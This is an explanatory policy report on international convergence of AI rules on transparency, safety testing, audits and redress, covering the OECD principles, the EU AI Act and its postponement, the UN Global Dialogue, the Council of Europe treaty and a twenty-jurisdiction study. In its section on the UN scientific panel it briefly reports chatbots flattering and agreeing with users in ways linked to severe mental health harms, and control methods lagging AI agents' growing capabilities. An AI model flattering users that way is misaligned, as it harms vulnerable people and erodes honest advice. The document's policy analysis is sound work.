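# International convergence on AI transparency, safety testing, audits and redress: from shared principles to working mechanisms

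## What a common minimum for AI rules would mean

A common minimum for artificial intelligence (AI) rules is what several jurisdictions all expect of companies that build or use AI, though each may demand more. Governments already have a shared text to start from. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, welcomed principles drawn from them. When the OECD revised its text in May 2024 to address generative AI, it counted 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same number in October 2026.

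The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recommends that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, that systems stay safe under foreseeable misuse, and that records let someone trace an output back through the data and decisions behind it. But many of these recommendations carry a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context", and they apply to "AI actors", a term that covers everyone with an active part in designing, building or running a system. The document is also soft law, a term for guidance, codes and standards that create no enforceable duty by themselves. It expresses a political commitment, and governments are expected to do their best to meet it. A government can therefore endorse the whole document without settling who must act, when, and what happens if nobody does.

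Legislators fill those gaps differently. In *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024) had to break the five OECD principles into 74 separate requirements to compare 11 AI rulebooks, some of them still drafts, from seven jurisdictions. On telling people when AI is in use, for example, China required public disclosure for recommendation algorithms, Brazil's bill required it for systems that interact with people, and South Korea's bill required it for high-risk systems, yet all three fit the same OECD sentence. Some of those texts have since changed (South Korea's is now law), but the wider pattern seems to hold: *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds national strategies converging on principles such as explainability and reliability, but much less on regulation.

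Governments also continue to issue principles that impose no duties. In August 2026, South Korea's government announced national AI ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), experts describe them as closer to a broad declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government promised to add case-based guidance and checklists later.

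### Four expectations

The main candidates for a common minimum are transparency, safety testing, auditability and redress. The OECD text supports them unevenly.

Transparency means giving people useful information about an AI system. The most basic kind is telling them that they are dealing with one, as when a bank's chat window displays a notice that software is answering. The OECD principle also covers a system's capabilities and limits and, "where feasible and useful", the factors behind a particular output.

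Safety testing means checking how a system behaves before it can hurt anyone and again once it is in use. The maker of a symptom-checking app might run it on several thousand old cases with known diagnoses and count the emergencies it misses. The OECD text states that systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk and that people should be able to override, repair or retire one that misbehaves, but it does not describe how to test for this. It mentions testing in its definition of a system's life cycle and again where it suggests that governments consider providing controlled environments for trying out systems, but neither passage is an instruction to developers to run tests.

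A system is auditable if an outsider can examine it against stated criteria and record a finding. If a recruitment firm keeps the logs of its CV-ranking tool, an examiner can work out a year later why the tool placed older applicants near the bottom. Under the OECD principle on accountability, datasets, processes and decisions should be traceable. Traceability makes an audit possible, but the principle does not require anyone to commission one.

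Redress means that an affected person can obtain an explanation, a human review, a correction or compensation. If a scoring system turns down a couple's mortgage because it misread their income, they can learn the reason, ask a person to review the decision, and get it changed. The OECD text supports redress less than it supports the other parts of the minimum. Under the text, people harmed by an output should have information that lets them challenge it, but there is no provision for a body to hear the challenge or for a remedy.

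### How deep agreement can go

Two governments can agree on any of these expectations at very different depths. Imagine a company that sells its CV-ranking tool in two countries.

At the shallowest level, the countries share a vocabulary. Both define "AI system" in the same way, so the company's lawyers can tell whether both laws cover the tool. The OECD's definition, which it rewrote in 2023, serves this purpose. With a shared report format, the company can send the same report on the tool to both governments, though each may draw its own conclusions. A shared test method goes further, because both countries measure bias in the same way and can compare the results. One may still tolerate a gap that the other forbids, and each may insist on running the test at home. Mutual recognition removes the need to repeat the test, because one regulator accepts a test, audit or approval made under the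 other's system. At the deepest level, both countries impose the same legal duty on the same party, with the same consequences for breach.

This ladder is a simplification. According to APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, the OECD has identified 11 forms of regulatory cooperation, and New Zealand uses a spectrum, based on its experience with Australia, that runs from unilateral action through informal cooperation to full harmonisation. States can skip rungs. Mutual recognition requires enough confidence in the other side's checks, but the rules need not be identical. The OECD's 2013 review *International Regulatory Co-operation* found that governments were moving away from complete harmonisation and towards more flexible arrangements such as mutual recognition.

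Discussion and information sharing require less of governments than deeper forms of convergence but may also reduce friction less, according to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The institute also found little research on which mechanisms work best, and when. The OECD had made a similar criticism in its 2013 review, saying that governments chose between forms of cooperation without clearly understanding their costs and benefits. Without a general body of evidence, the case for deeper convergence in AI has to rest on particular examples.

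Convergence also differs from interoperability, although writers often treat the two as the same. Rules converge when they become more alike. They are interoperable when one piece of evidence or one procedure satisfies several of them, even if the rules themselves differ. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and treats harmonisation as effectively the same concept because both simplify the landscape. That works if the only concern is the amount of paperwork, but identical rules are not always interoperable. If two countries passed the same audit requirement word for word but each accepted only auditors it had licensed, a company operating in both would still pay for two audits. Two countries with quite different laws could both accept one test report. Convergence usually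 requires legislatures to change the law, while interoperability may need only a regulator willing to accept a document.

Even where AI rules become more alike, they may only cover the same subjects in similar words. Convergence on comparable duties, with comparable consequences for breach, is harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds plenty of convergence in subjects and wording but little in duties and consequences.

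### Four questions for any rule

Whether a rule has practical effect or exists only formally can be judged by asking who bears the duty, what triggers it, who receives the result, and what happens after a failure.

Who bears a duty matters because several firms are usually involved in one AI product. For example, one company may train a model, a second build it into a hiring tool, and a third use the tool on applicants. Laws commonly distinguish the provider, which builds or supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If a rule applies to everyone "according to their respective roles", as the OECD principles do, each of the three companies can reasonably believe that another should act.

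Laws differ even more in what triggers a duty. A duty may begin when a company puts a product on sale, when a model passes a threshold of computing power, when someone uses AI in a listed field such as lending, or when harm occurs. Two laws with identical wording on testing can therefore cover almost entirely different products.

A company may have to publish the result of a test or audit, file it with a regulator, hand it to a customer or give it to the person affected. A regulator can order changes but may keep the findings confidential. If the report is published, journalists can read it, but they cannot demand the data behind it. The consequences for the company range from none to a fine or a ban on sales. The OECD principles provide only for a committee to report to the OECD Council on their implementation at least once every ten years.

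A duty to prove that a product is safe achieves little while nobody is ready to receive the proof, as a recent European case shows. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, duties on providers of high-risk systems such as CV-ranking tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The law set out who had to comply, what triggered the duties and the fines for breach. But the technical standards that would have shown providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date by 16 months. Its preamble cites both delays and the risk of much higher compliance costs, so the lack of authorities ready to supervise was not the only cause.

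### Where the main jurisdictions start

**The European Union** has the broadest law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a short list of practices and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. These are either systems for listed uses, which the National Law Review summarises as including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. For some high-risk systems, an outside body must carry out the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems that talk to people or generate content. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products.

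These parts start at different times, and the Omnibus moved several of the dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by content generators already on the market before August 2026; a new ban covering AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
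| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

*EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026), published by the technology site ZDNet Korea, reported on the August 2026 step, when the power to penalise providers of general-purpose models took effect. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception, with a final deadline of August 2030. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the main regime and into the EU's separate machinery law.

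**The United States** has binding rules in some states and a voluntary approach at the federal level. Faveri and colleagues, whose survey ends in October 2025, found no federal law or regulation that applied to systems such as large language models. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may, but need not, give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. The purpose of the 30 days of access remains vague. A federal standards centre has separate agreements with five leading developers to evaluate models before release, but it is unclear whether these evaluations will be linked to the access given under the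 order.

US states have been passing their own AI laws. California alone had adopted some 17, most of them narrow, by the time of the survey by Faveri and colleagues. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The legal fight over whether the federal government can override state laws continues. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal attempt since that December. This makes the United States an awkward partner for other governments, because the federal government conducts the diplomacy while the states impose the binding duties.

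**China** regulates particular uses of AI. Giardini and colleagues describe three sets of binding rules: on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the artificial generation or alteration of images, sound and video) and generative AI. Which rules apply depends on the kind of service a company offers. Labelling rules are stricter for content that might confuse or mislead the public.

**South Korea's** AI framework act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and places duties on AI businesses, including a duty to label AI-generated output, as Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains. The act also identifies areas with a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists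 the assessment of school pupils among them. Foreign companies above certain thresholds, including a million average daily users in the country, must appoint a local representative, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

The penalties are mild for now. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about US$21,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, or defying an order or inspection. That is a trivial sum for a large developer. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is more serious. But officials have promised a grace period of at least a year before they impose fines, during which they intend to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

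## Two negotiated routes: the UN Global Dialogue and the Council of Europe treaty

Two international organisations have tried to bring national approaches to AI closer together. The United Nations holds a yearly, non-binding discussion open to every state. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has written a treaty that will bind only the states that ratify it. The UN process has far more participants but has so far produced almost nothing a regulator could apply. The treaty covers testing and redress in more detail, but it is not yet in force.

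### The UN mandate

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which states adopted by consensus in August 2025. The resolution also set up a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research once a year. In the Dialogue, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

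The resolution's seven themes for the Dialogue include safe and trustworthy systems, the interoperability of governance approaches, and transparency, accountability and human oversight. Participants can therefore discuss tests and audits, but they cannot adopt rules on them. Each session ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue presents this format as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation.

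### What the Geneva session produced

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Some other reports put the number of participants as high as 4,200.

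The co-chairs, who are the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published the 18-page summary in September. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN's digital technology office reproduces in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development and innovation, but it also carries risks, and access to it is not enough without the capacity to use it.
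- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, need consideration throughout the life cycle of AI.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to look for inclusive and interoperable approaches.

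None of the four statements mentions safety testing, audits, redress or transparency, although transparency was in the title of one of the session's four discussion clusters. The statement on human rights does not specify who must consider them or what happens if nobody does. An AI developer could accept all four statements without changing anything it does. Governments did not agree on them as a text either, since the UN describes them as the co-chairs' own observations, "not a negotiated outcome document".

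Several organisations made more specific proposals. Data Privacy Brasil's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) called for money for independent audits, evaluations in many languages and regional testing facilities led from developing countries, which could then check systems before using them in welfare, health or policing. CFG, a European think tank, proposed an intergovernmental expert group on common audit methods. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* called for human rights impact assessments and asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on practices such as social scoring in their summary. The four areas of convergence included none of these mechanisms.

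### Different priorities

Part of the explanation is that governments and other participants wanted different things from the Dialogue. The consultations before Geneva drew 1,532 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims compete for money and attention, but they also depend on each other. For example, a ministry with no trained evaluators can do little with a developer's test results. Regional testing facilities like those Data Privacy Brasil proposed would serve both aims, so they are probably an easier subject for a universal forum than a common safety threshold.

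Governments also differ on human rights, at least in their public statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the Geneva statements. It finds no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law. The scholars conclude that jurisdictions disagree on the need for a global approach based on human rights. They expect universal access to AI, along with the capability to govern it, to be a better basis for commitments.

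However, a country's silence on human rights in a speech is weak evidence that it opposes them. Japan signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI in February 2025. Australia, which invoked human rights in Geneva and helped negotiate the treaty, has not signed it.

### The scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel, chaired jointly by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report a few days before the Geneva session. The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Tanner and colleagues cite the panel's finding that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The report also documents links between severe mental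 health harms and the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users.

The panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Any rule on testing the most capable models therefore depends heavily on these two governments, whatever the other 191 UN members agree. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July meeting doubted the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two cooperated on specific issues.

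The panel made no policy recommendations. Its mandate calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work on evidence. It can therefore tell governments that developers measure risks poorly before release, but not which test to require. Its planned brief on how effective governance instruments are may be more useful for convergence, because there is little research on which forms of cooperation work.

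### A common baseline and shared sandboxes

The second session of the Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue continues. Some experts at the July meeting pointed out that its current mandate covers only one more session, although the UN describes it as a recurring event.

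The starting positions are still far apart. The first co-chairs acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Two people led the Geneva discussions on safety: Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026), they suggest what governments could agree on. They argue that new AI systems should undergo independent tests against agreed capability thresholds before release, that developers should publish their safety protocols, and that incidents should be clearly monitored and reported. These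 proposals are much closer to a common minimum than anything in the four areas of convergence.

They do not expect the UN to impose all this. Their more immediate request is for the UN to build a common reference baseline from existing documents, including the OECD principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the G7's code of conduct for developers, companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and technical standards. Each country could then see what others already treat as a minimum and decide what to build first.

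A baseline of this kind would spare small ministries the work of comparing all those documents. But the documents are mostly voluntary, and combining them would not make them binding. Whoever compiled the baseline would also have to settle questions that general wording leaves open, such as whether a test is "independent" if the developer pays for it. And Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want to ground the baseline in international human rights law, which several delegations did not mention in their Geneva statements.

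Their other main proposal is cross-border regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under regulators' supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. A small group of countries would jointly run a handful of these and share what they learned. The model is the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which financial regulators let firms test products in several countries. For instance, two regulators could supervise one trial of a CV-ranking tool and find out which results each would accept from the other.

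The sandboxes look like the more practical part of the plan. They need only a few willing regulators, so no other state can block them, and they would produce direct evidence of whether one test can serve two legal systems. The baseline document would need much broader agreement at the UN and might change nothing. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also call for a trust fund, like the one that funds the UN's climate science panel, so that governments and researchers with less money can take part.

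### Child safety

Child safety has the widest support of any subject in these discussions. Harm to children is the only specific harm the co-chairs named in their four areas, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out among the recurring themes. In Geneva, the UN Secretary-General announced an AI Child Safety Pledge.

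Three weeks earlier, at their summit in Évian, France, the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had called for a safer digital space for minors. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' declaration includes commitments to safety by design, age-appropriate AI systems, and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The leaders also want advanced economies to move from isolated national rules towards a harmonised, interoperable framework. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the summit's discussions but did not necessarily endorse the declaration.

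Some of these commitments are much easier to turn into rules than others. The commitment on abuse material is the most concrete, because lawmakers can specify the forbidden output, as the EU did in its new ban.

The phrase "appropriate to the user's age" is harder to apply. The G7 example is a chatbot that adapts its language when it talks to children. To enforce that, a regulator would need to know how the company should establish a user's age, which ages count, what test shows that the language is suitable, and who sees the results. The commitments that Tanner and colleagues list specify none of this. A pledge also creates no legal duty, even for those who make it.

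Agreement on child safety may not spread to other subjects either. Every state could ban the same abuse images without accepting another country's tests or audits.

### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe's (2024) Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It places duties on states, which must then influence what public bodies and companies do. The convention covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from design to retirement.

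On redress, the treaty goes well beyond the OECD principles. Suppose a welfare office's fraud-detection software confuses a woman with somebody else, and she loses her benefits. Under Article 14, on remedies, the state must ensure that the system and its use are documented, and that this record goes to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to her. The record must contain enough information for her to contest the decision, and she must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. National law determines what she receives if her complaint succeeds. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards wherever AI significantly affects human rights, and also covers notifying people that they are interacting with a machine.

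Article 16 of the treaty requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. The measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and after significant changes. Each state must assess whether any uses call for a ban or moratorium. However, the treaty does not specify a test method or a pass mark. An auditor could use the documentation, but none of the treaty's articles requires an audit.

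The Council of Europe's Committee on AI adopted a method for carrying out the assessments in November 2024. It is called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. For the welfare software, assessors would first look at what the software is for, how its makers built it and where the office will use it, which helps them decide whether a full assessment is necessary. They would consult people whom the system might affect, such as claimants. They would then judge how serious, likely and reversible each possible harm is, and how many people it could affect. Finally, they would plan how to reduce the harms and give people access to a remedy.

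HUDERIA is guidance, and states may adapt it or use something else. At best, it gives them a shared way to organise an assessment. Two teams could follow the same steps and still disagree about whether the risk of wrongly stopping someone's benefits is acceptable.

### Companies and national security

States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other private companies, each state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty.

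The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations, which already differ on how the treaty will cover private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, which may be voluntary according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). That report accompanies the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The maker of a CV-ranking tool could therefore face legal duties in one country and a voluntary code in another, even if both countries fully comply with the treaty.

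The EU's choice looks firmest, but it ties the treaty to the AI Act's timetable. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, two months before it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The treaty also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. Under the explanatory report, the national security exclusion is fairly narrow. Ordinary police work is still covered unless national security is at stake, and so are dual-use systems intended for purposes other than national security. But the treaty sets up no outside body to check a government's claim that national security is involved. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

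### Who has joined

The treaty had 21 signatories in late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. For it to enter into force, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify it, at least three of them member states. Even if all four did so in December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until April 2027.

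Most of the signatories are European. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU signed as a bloc. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African state has signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica (Bogantes Zamora's country), the Holy See, Mexico and Peru took part in the negotiations but have not signed.

China, India, Brazil and South Korea did not take part in the negotiations. They cannot join yet, because the Council of Europe may invite states that did not help draft the treaty only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party consents. Slow ratification therefore also prevents the treaty from spreading to other regions. Meanwhile, China is building an alternative. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the experts whose discussion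 Tanner and colleagues summarise, none of the signatories was Western, few were African, and the agreement contained few clear commitments.

### Whether the wording is too loose to bind

The main objection to the treaty is that a state could ratify it and change very little. The explanatory report gives this objection a good deal of support. States may rely on measures that they already have, and these can include guidance and internal procedures that are not legally binding. The drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. The articles themselves contain many qualifications, though not all of them do:

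| Subject | What each state must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies (Article 14) | Ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations | "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" |
| Notice (Article 15) | Seek to ensure that people know they are interacting with AI | "as appropriate for the context" |
| Testing (Article 16) | Require tests before first use and after significant changes | "where appropriate" |
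| Reporting (Article 24) | Report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that | None |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Establish or designate an independent body with the necessary powers and resources | None |

The objection is strongest on testing, because a government that never finds a test "appropriate" would be hard to prove wrong. It is weaker on institutions, since a state with no independent oversight body for AI would clearly be in breach. The requirement for a complaints route is also fairly firm. States cannot opt out of articles they dislike, because the treaty permits only one reservation, for federal states.

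That reservation allows a federal government to leave matters within its states' powers to the states and only encourage them to act. In the United States, where states impose most of the binding AI duties, the treaty might therefore have little effect on the laws that matter most.

Enforcement between countries is also weak. The parties will meet in a conference that can make recommendations. If two of them disagree about what the treaty requires, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides no court for such disputes and no penalty for a state that fails to comply.

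Defenders of the treaty can reply that governments with such different legal systems would not have signed anything stricter. The explanatory report justifies the flexibility on the grounds that the states involved have different legal systems and traditions. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that the negotiating context affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies. Flexibility could also be a first stage. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, states can strengthen their declarations on private companies at any time, and the drafters expected states that had chosen other measures to develop their approach.

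The reply plausibly explains the signatures. Few other binding texts on AI could have attracted the EU, Japan and the United States, whose domestic approaches differ so much. But signing does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations, and the loose wording has not yet led many governments to ratify it. More than two years after the treaty opened for signature, none of the 20 individual states that signed it had done so.

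## What twenty jurisdictions have written into their rules

Governments can write national rules without waiting for a treaty, and many already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which Josephine Schwab and four colleagues published in August 2026, compares 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. The researchers recorded each relevant provision separately, including who must act and whether the text is binding. They left out the Council of Europe treaty because that treaty addresses AI systems at large, not the capabilities of general-purpose models.

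### The sample and the search

The twenty jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. None is home to a frontier developer, which here means a company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that threshold.

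Schwab and colleagues excluded the United States and China because the most capable models mostly come from there. Those two governments can regulate developers at home, while the other twenty jurisdictions must deal with models built abroad by companies they cannot license or tax. Excluding them makes the twenty easier to compare, but the figures then omit the two countries whose rules could affect frontier developers most directly, along with state laws such as California's.

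The researchers count France and Germany separately from the EU, although EU law binds both directly, so the same law can count three times. They also chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read. Their percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

In each jurisdiction they looked for four kinds of rule, which roughly follow a model from its development to the aftermath of an accident:

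| Area | What counts | What the rules usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require the result to go to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | An instruction to test a model or system, or to check claims about it | Most name a test without a pass mark |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Banned uses, capabilities or outcomes, and ways to detect them | 56% of the 127 prohibitions give no indication of who would notice a breach |
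| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after grave harm | Only 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence |

The four do not include redress or telling people that they are dealing with AI, so the study covers only part of a possible common minimum.

The researchers also recorded where they found no rule. They searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere, then showed the results to an outside expert. If nobody found a rule in one of the four areas, they entered a "confirmed absence". If they could not finish the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain. The final dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Other inventories of AI policy list only what exists, so a reader cannot tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked. A confirmed absence could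 still be wrong if the search missed a rule, and the team relied on AI-assisted translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

### Broad coverage, little binding law

According to the study's abstract, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. The conclusion gives fifteen instead of sixteen. Taiwan may explain the difference, because it is listed as having evaluation rules in the table of findings but as having none in the text. South Africa has no provisions in any area. Its government withdrew the only candidate, a draft AI policy, in April 2026.

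Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Many of the binding provisions do not apply to the company that built the model. The United Kingdom has twelve, all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Some of Brazil's apply to courts that adopt AI, and others to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Only the EU and South Korea make any duty depend on a property of the model. Elsewhere, duties usually depend on who uses the AI or what they use it for.

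### South Korea's binding duties

Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU legally obliges developers to test their models. They say in their abstract that none does, but in their chapter on evaluation they name two binding provisions that apply to the company that built a model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI framework act.

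The Korean act mostly supports the abstract. In the English version from KLRI (2025), a Korean legal research institute, the heading of Article 30 begins "Support for verification and certification", while Article 32 is an "Obligation to ensure" AI safety. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), an article-by-article analysis from a US think tank, classes Article 30 as soft law. Under that article, the science ministry offers information, administrative help and money to firms that voluntarily seek certification. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* likewise describes certification as something the minister "may support".

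ITIF's summary also mentions an obligation for high-impact AI under Article 30. But in CSET's translation, that category depends on use in listed fields such as health care and lending, so it would not cover a general-purpose model merely because the model is powerful. On this reading, only three provisions in the sample legally require someone to carry out an evaluation, not the four the researchers count, and only the EU's applies to the developer of a general-purpose model.

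South Korea does bind developers through Article 32, which requires a company that develops or provides an AI system above a computing threshold to plan how to manage the system's risks throughout its life, document this, and submit the results to the ministry. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds two conditions that must also be met, on how advanced the system is and how severe its risks are. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold, although a provider can contest the presumption. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none under Article 32.

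Enforcement is the weak point of Article 32. The act's fines are small, and ITIF does not list the lack of a risk plan among the failures they punish, so a company without a plan would pay nothing until it defied an order to produce one. Developers will probably have to run tests to assess their risks, but they seem free to choose which tests.

Companies have separate duties for high-impact systems. A company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. It should then assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but the law firm Shin & Kim words this duty as "must endeavor", which is hard to breach. Public purchasing may be a stronger incentive, because the government gives priority to products that have been assessed this way.

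### Tests without pass marks

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation. Only six are in binding law, and two of those set up institutions without requiring any evaluation. Ninety provide for self-assessment, in which an organisation tests the model it built or the system it uses. Thirty allow for an independent third party, and some of these leave the choice to the organisation. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, but does not require an outsider to do it.

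Self-assessment is cheap for governments, and developers know their own models best. But self-assessment also lets the company with the most to lose from a bad result choose the test. When rules call for outside review, the idea usually comes from older fields of regulation. The UAE's central bank, for instance, applies ordinary supplier supervision to AI. It expects the firms it licenses to have qualified external parties review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

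Most of the provisions name a test without specifying what counts as passing. Suppose a guideline calls for developers to red-team new chatbots, which means having testers try to make them misbehave. One developer could stop after 50 attempts and another after 50,000. If testers obtain instructions for a weapon once in every thousand attempts, the guideline doesn't establish whether the developer may release the chatbot.

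Some kinds of test also appear in the rules far more often than others. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions, while only four provisions concern whether people can stop or override a system. Only two, from the EU and the United Kingdom, concern human uplift (how much a model adds to what a user could already do), which is arguably the most important question for weapons.

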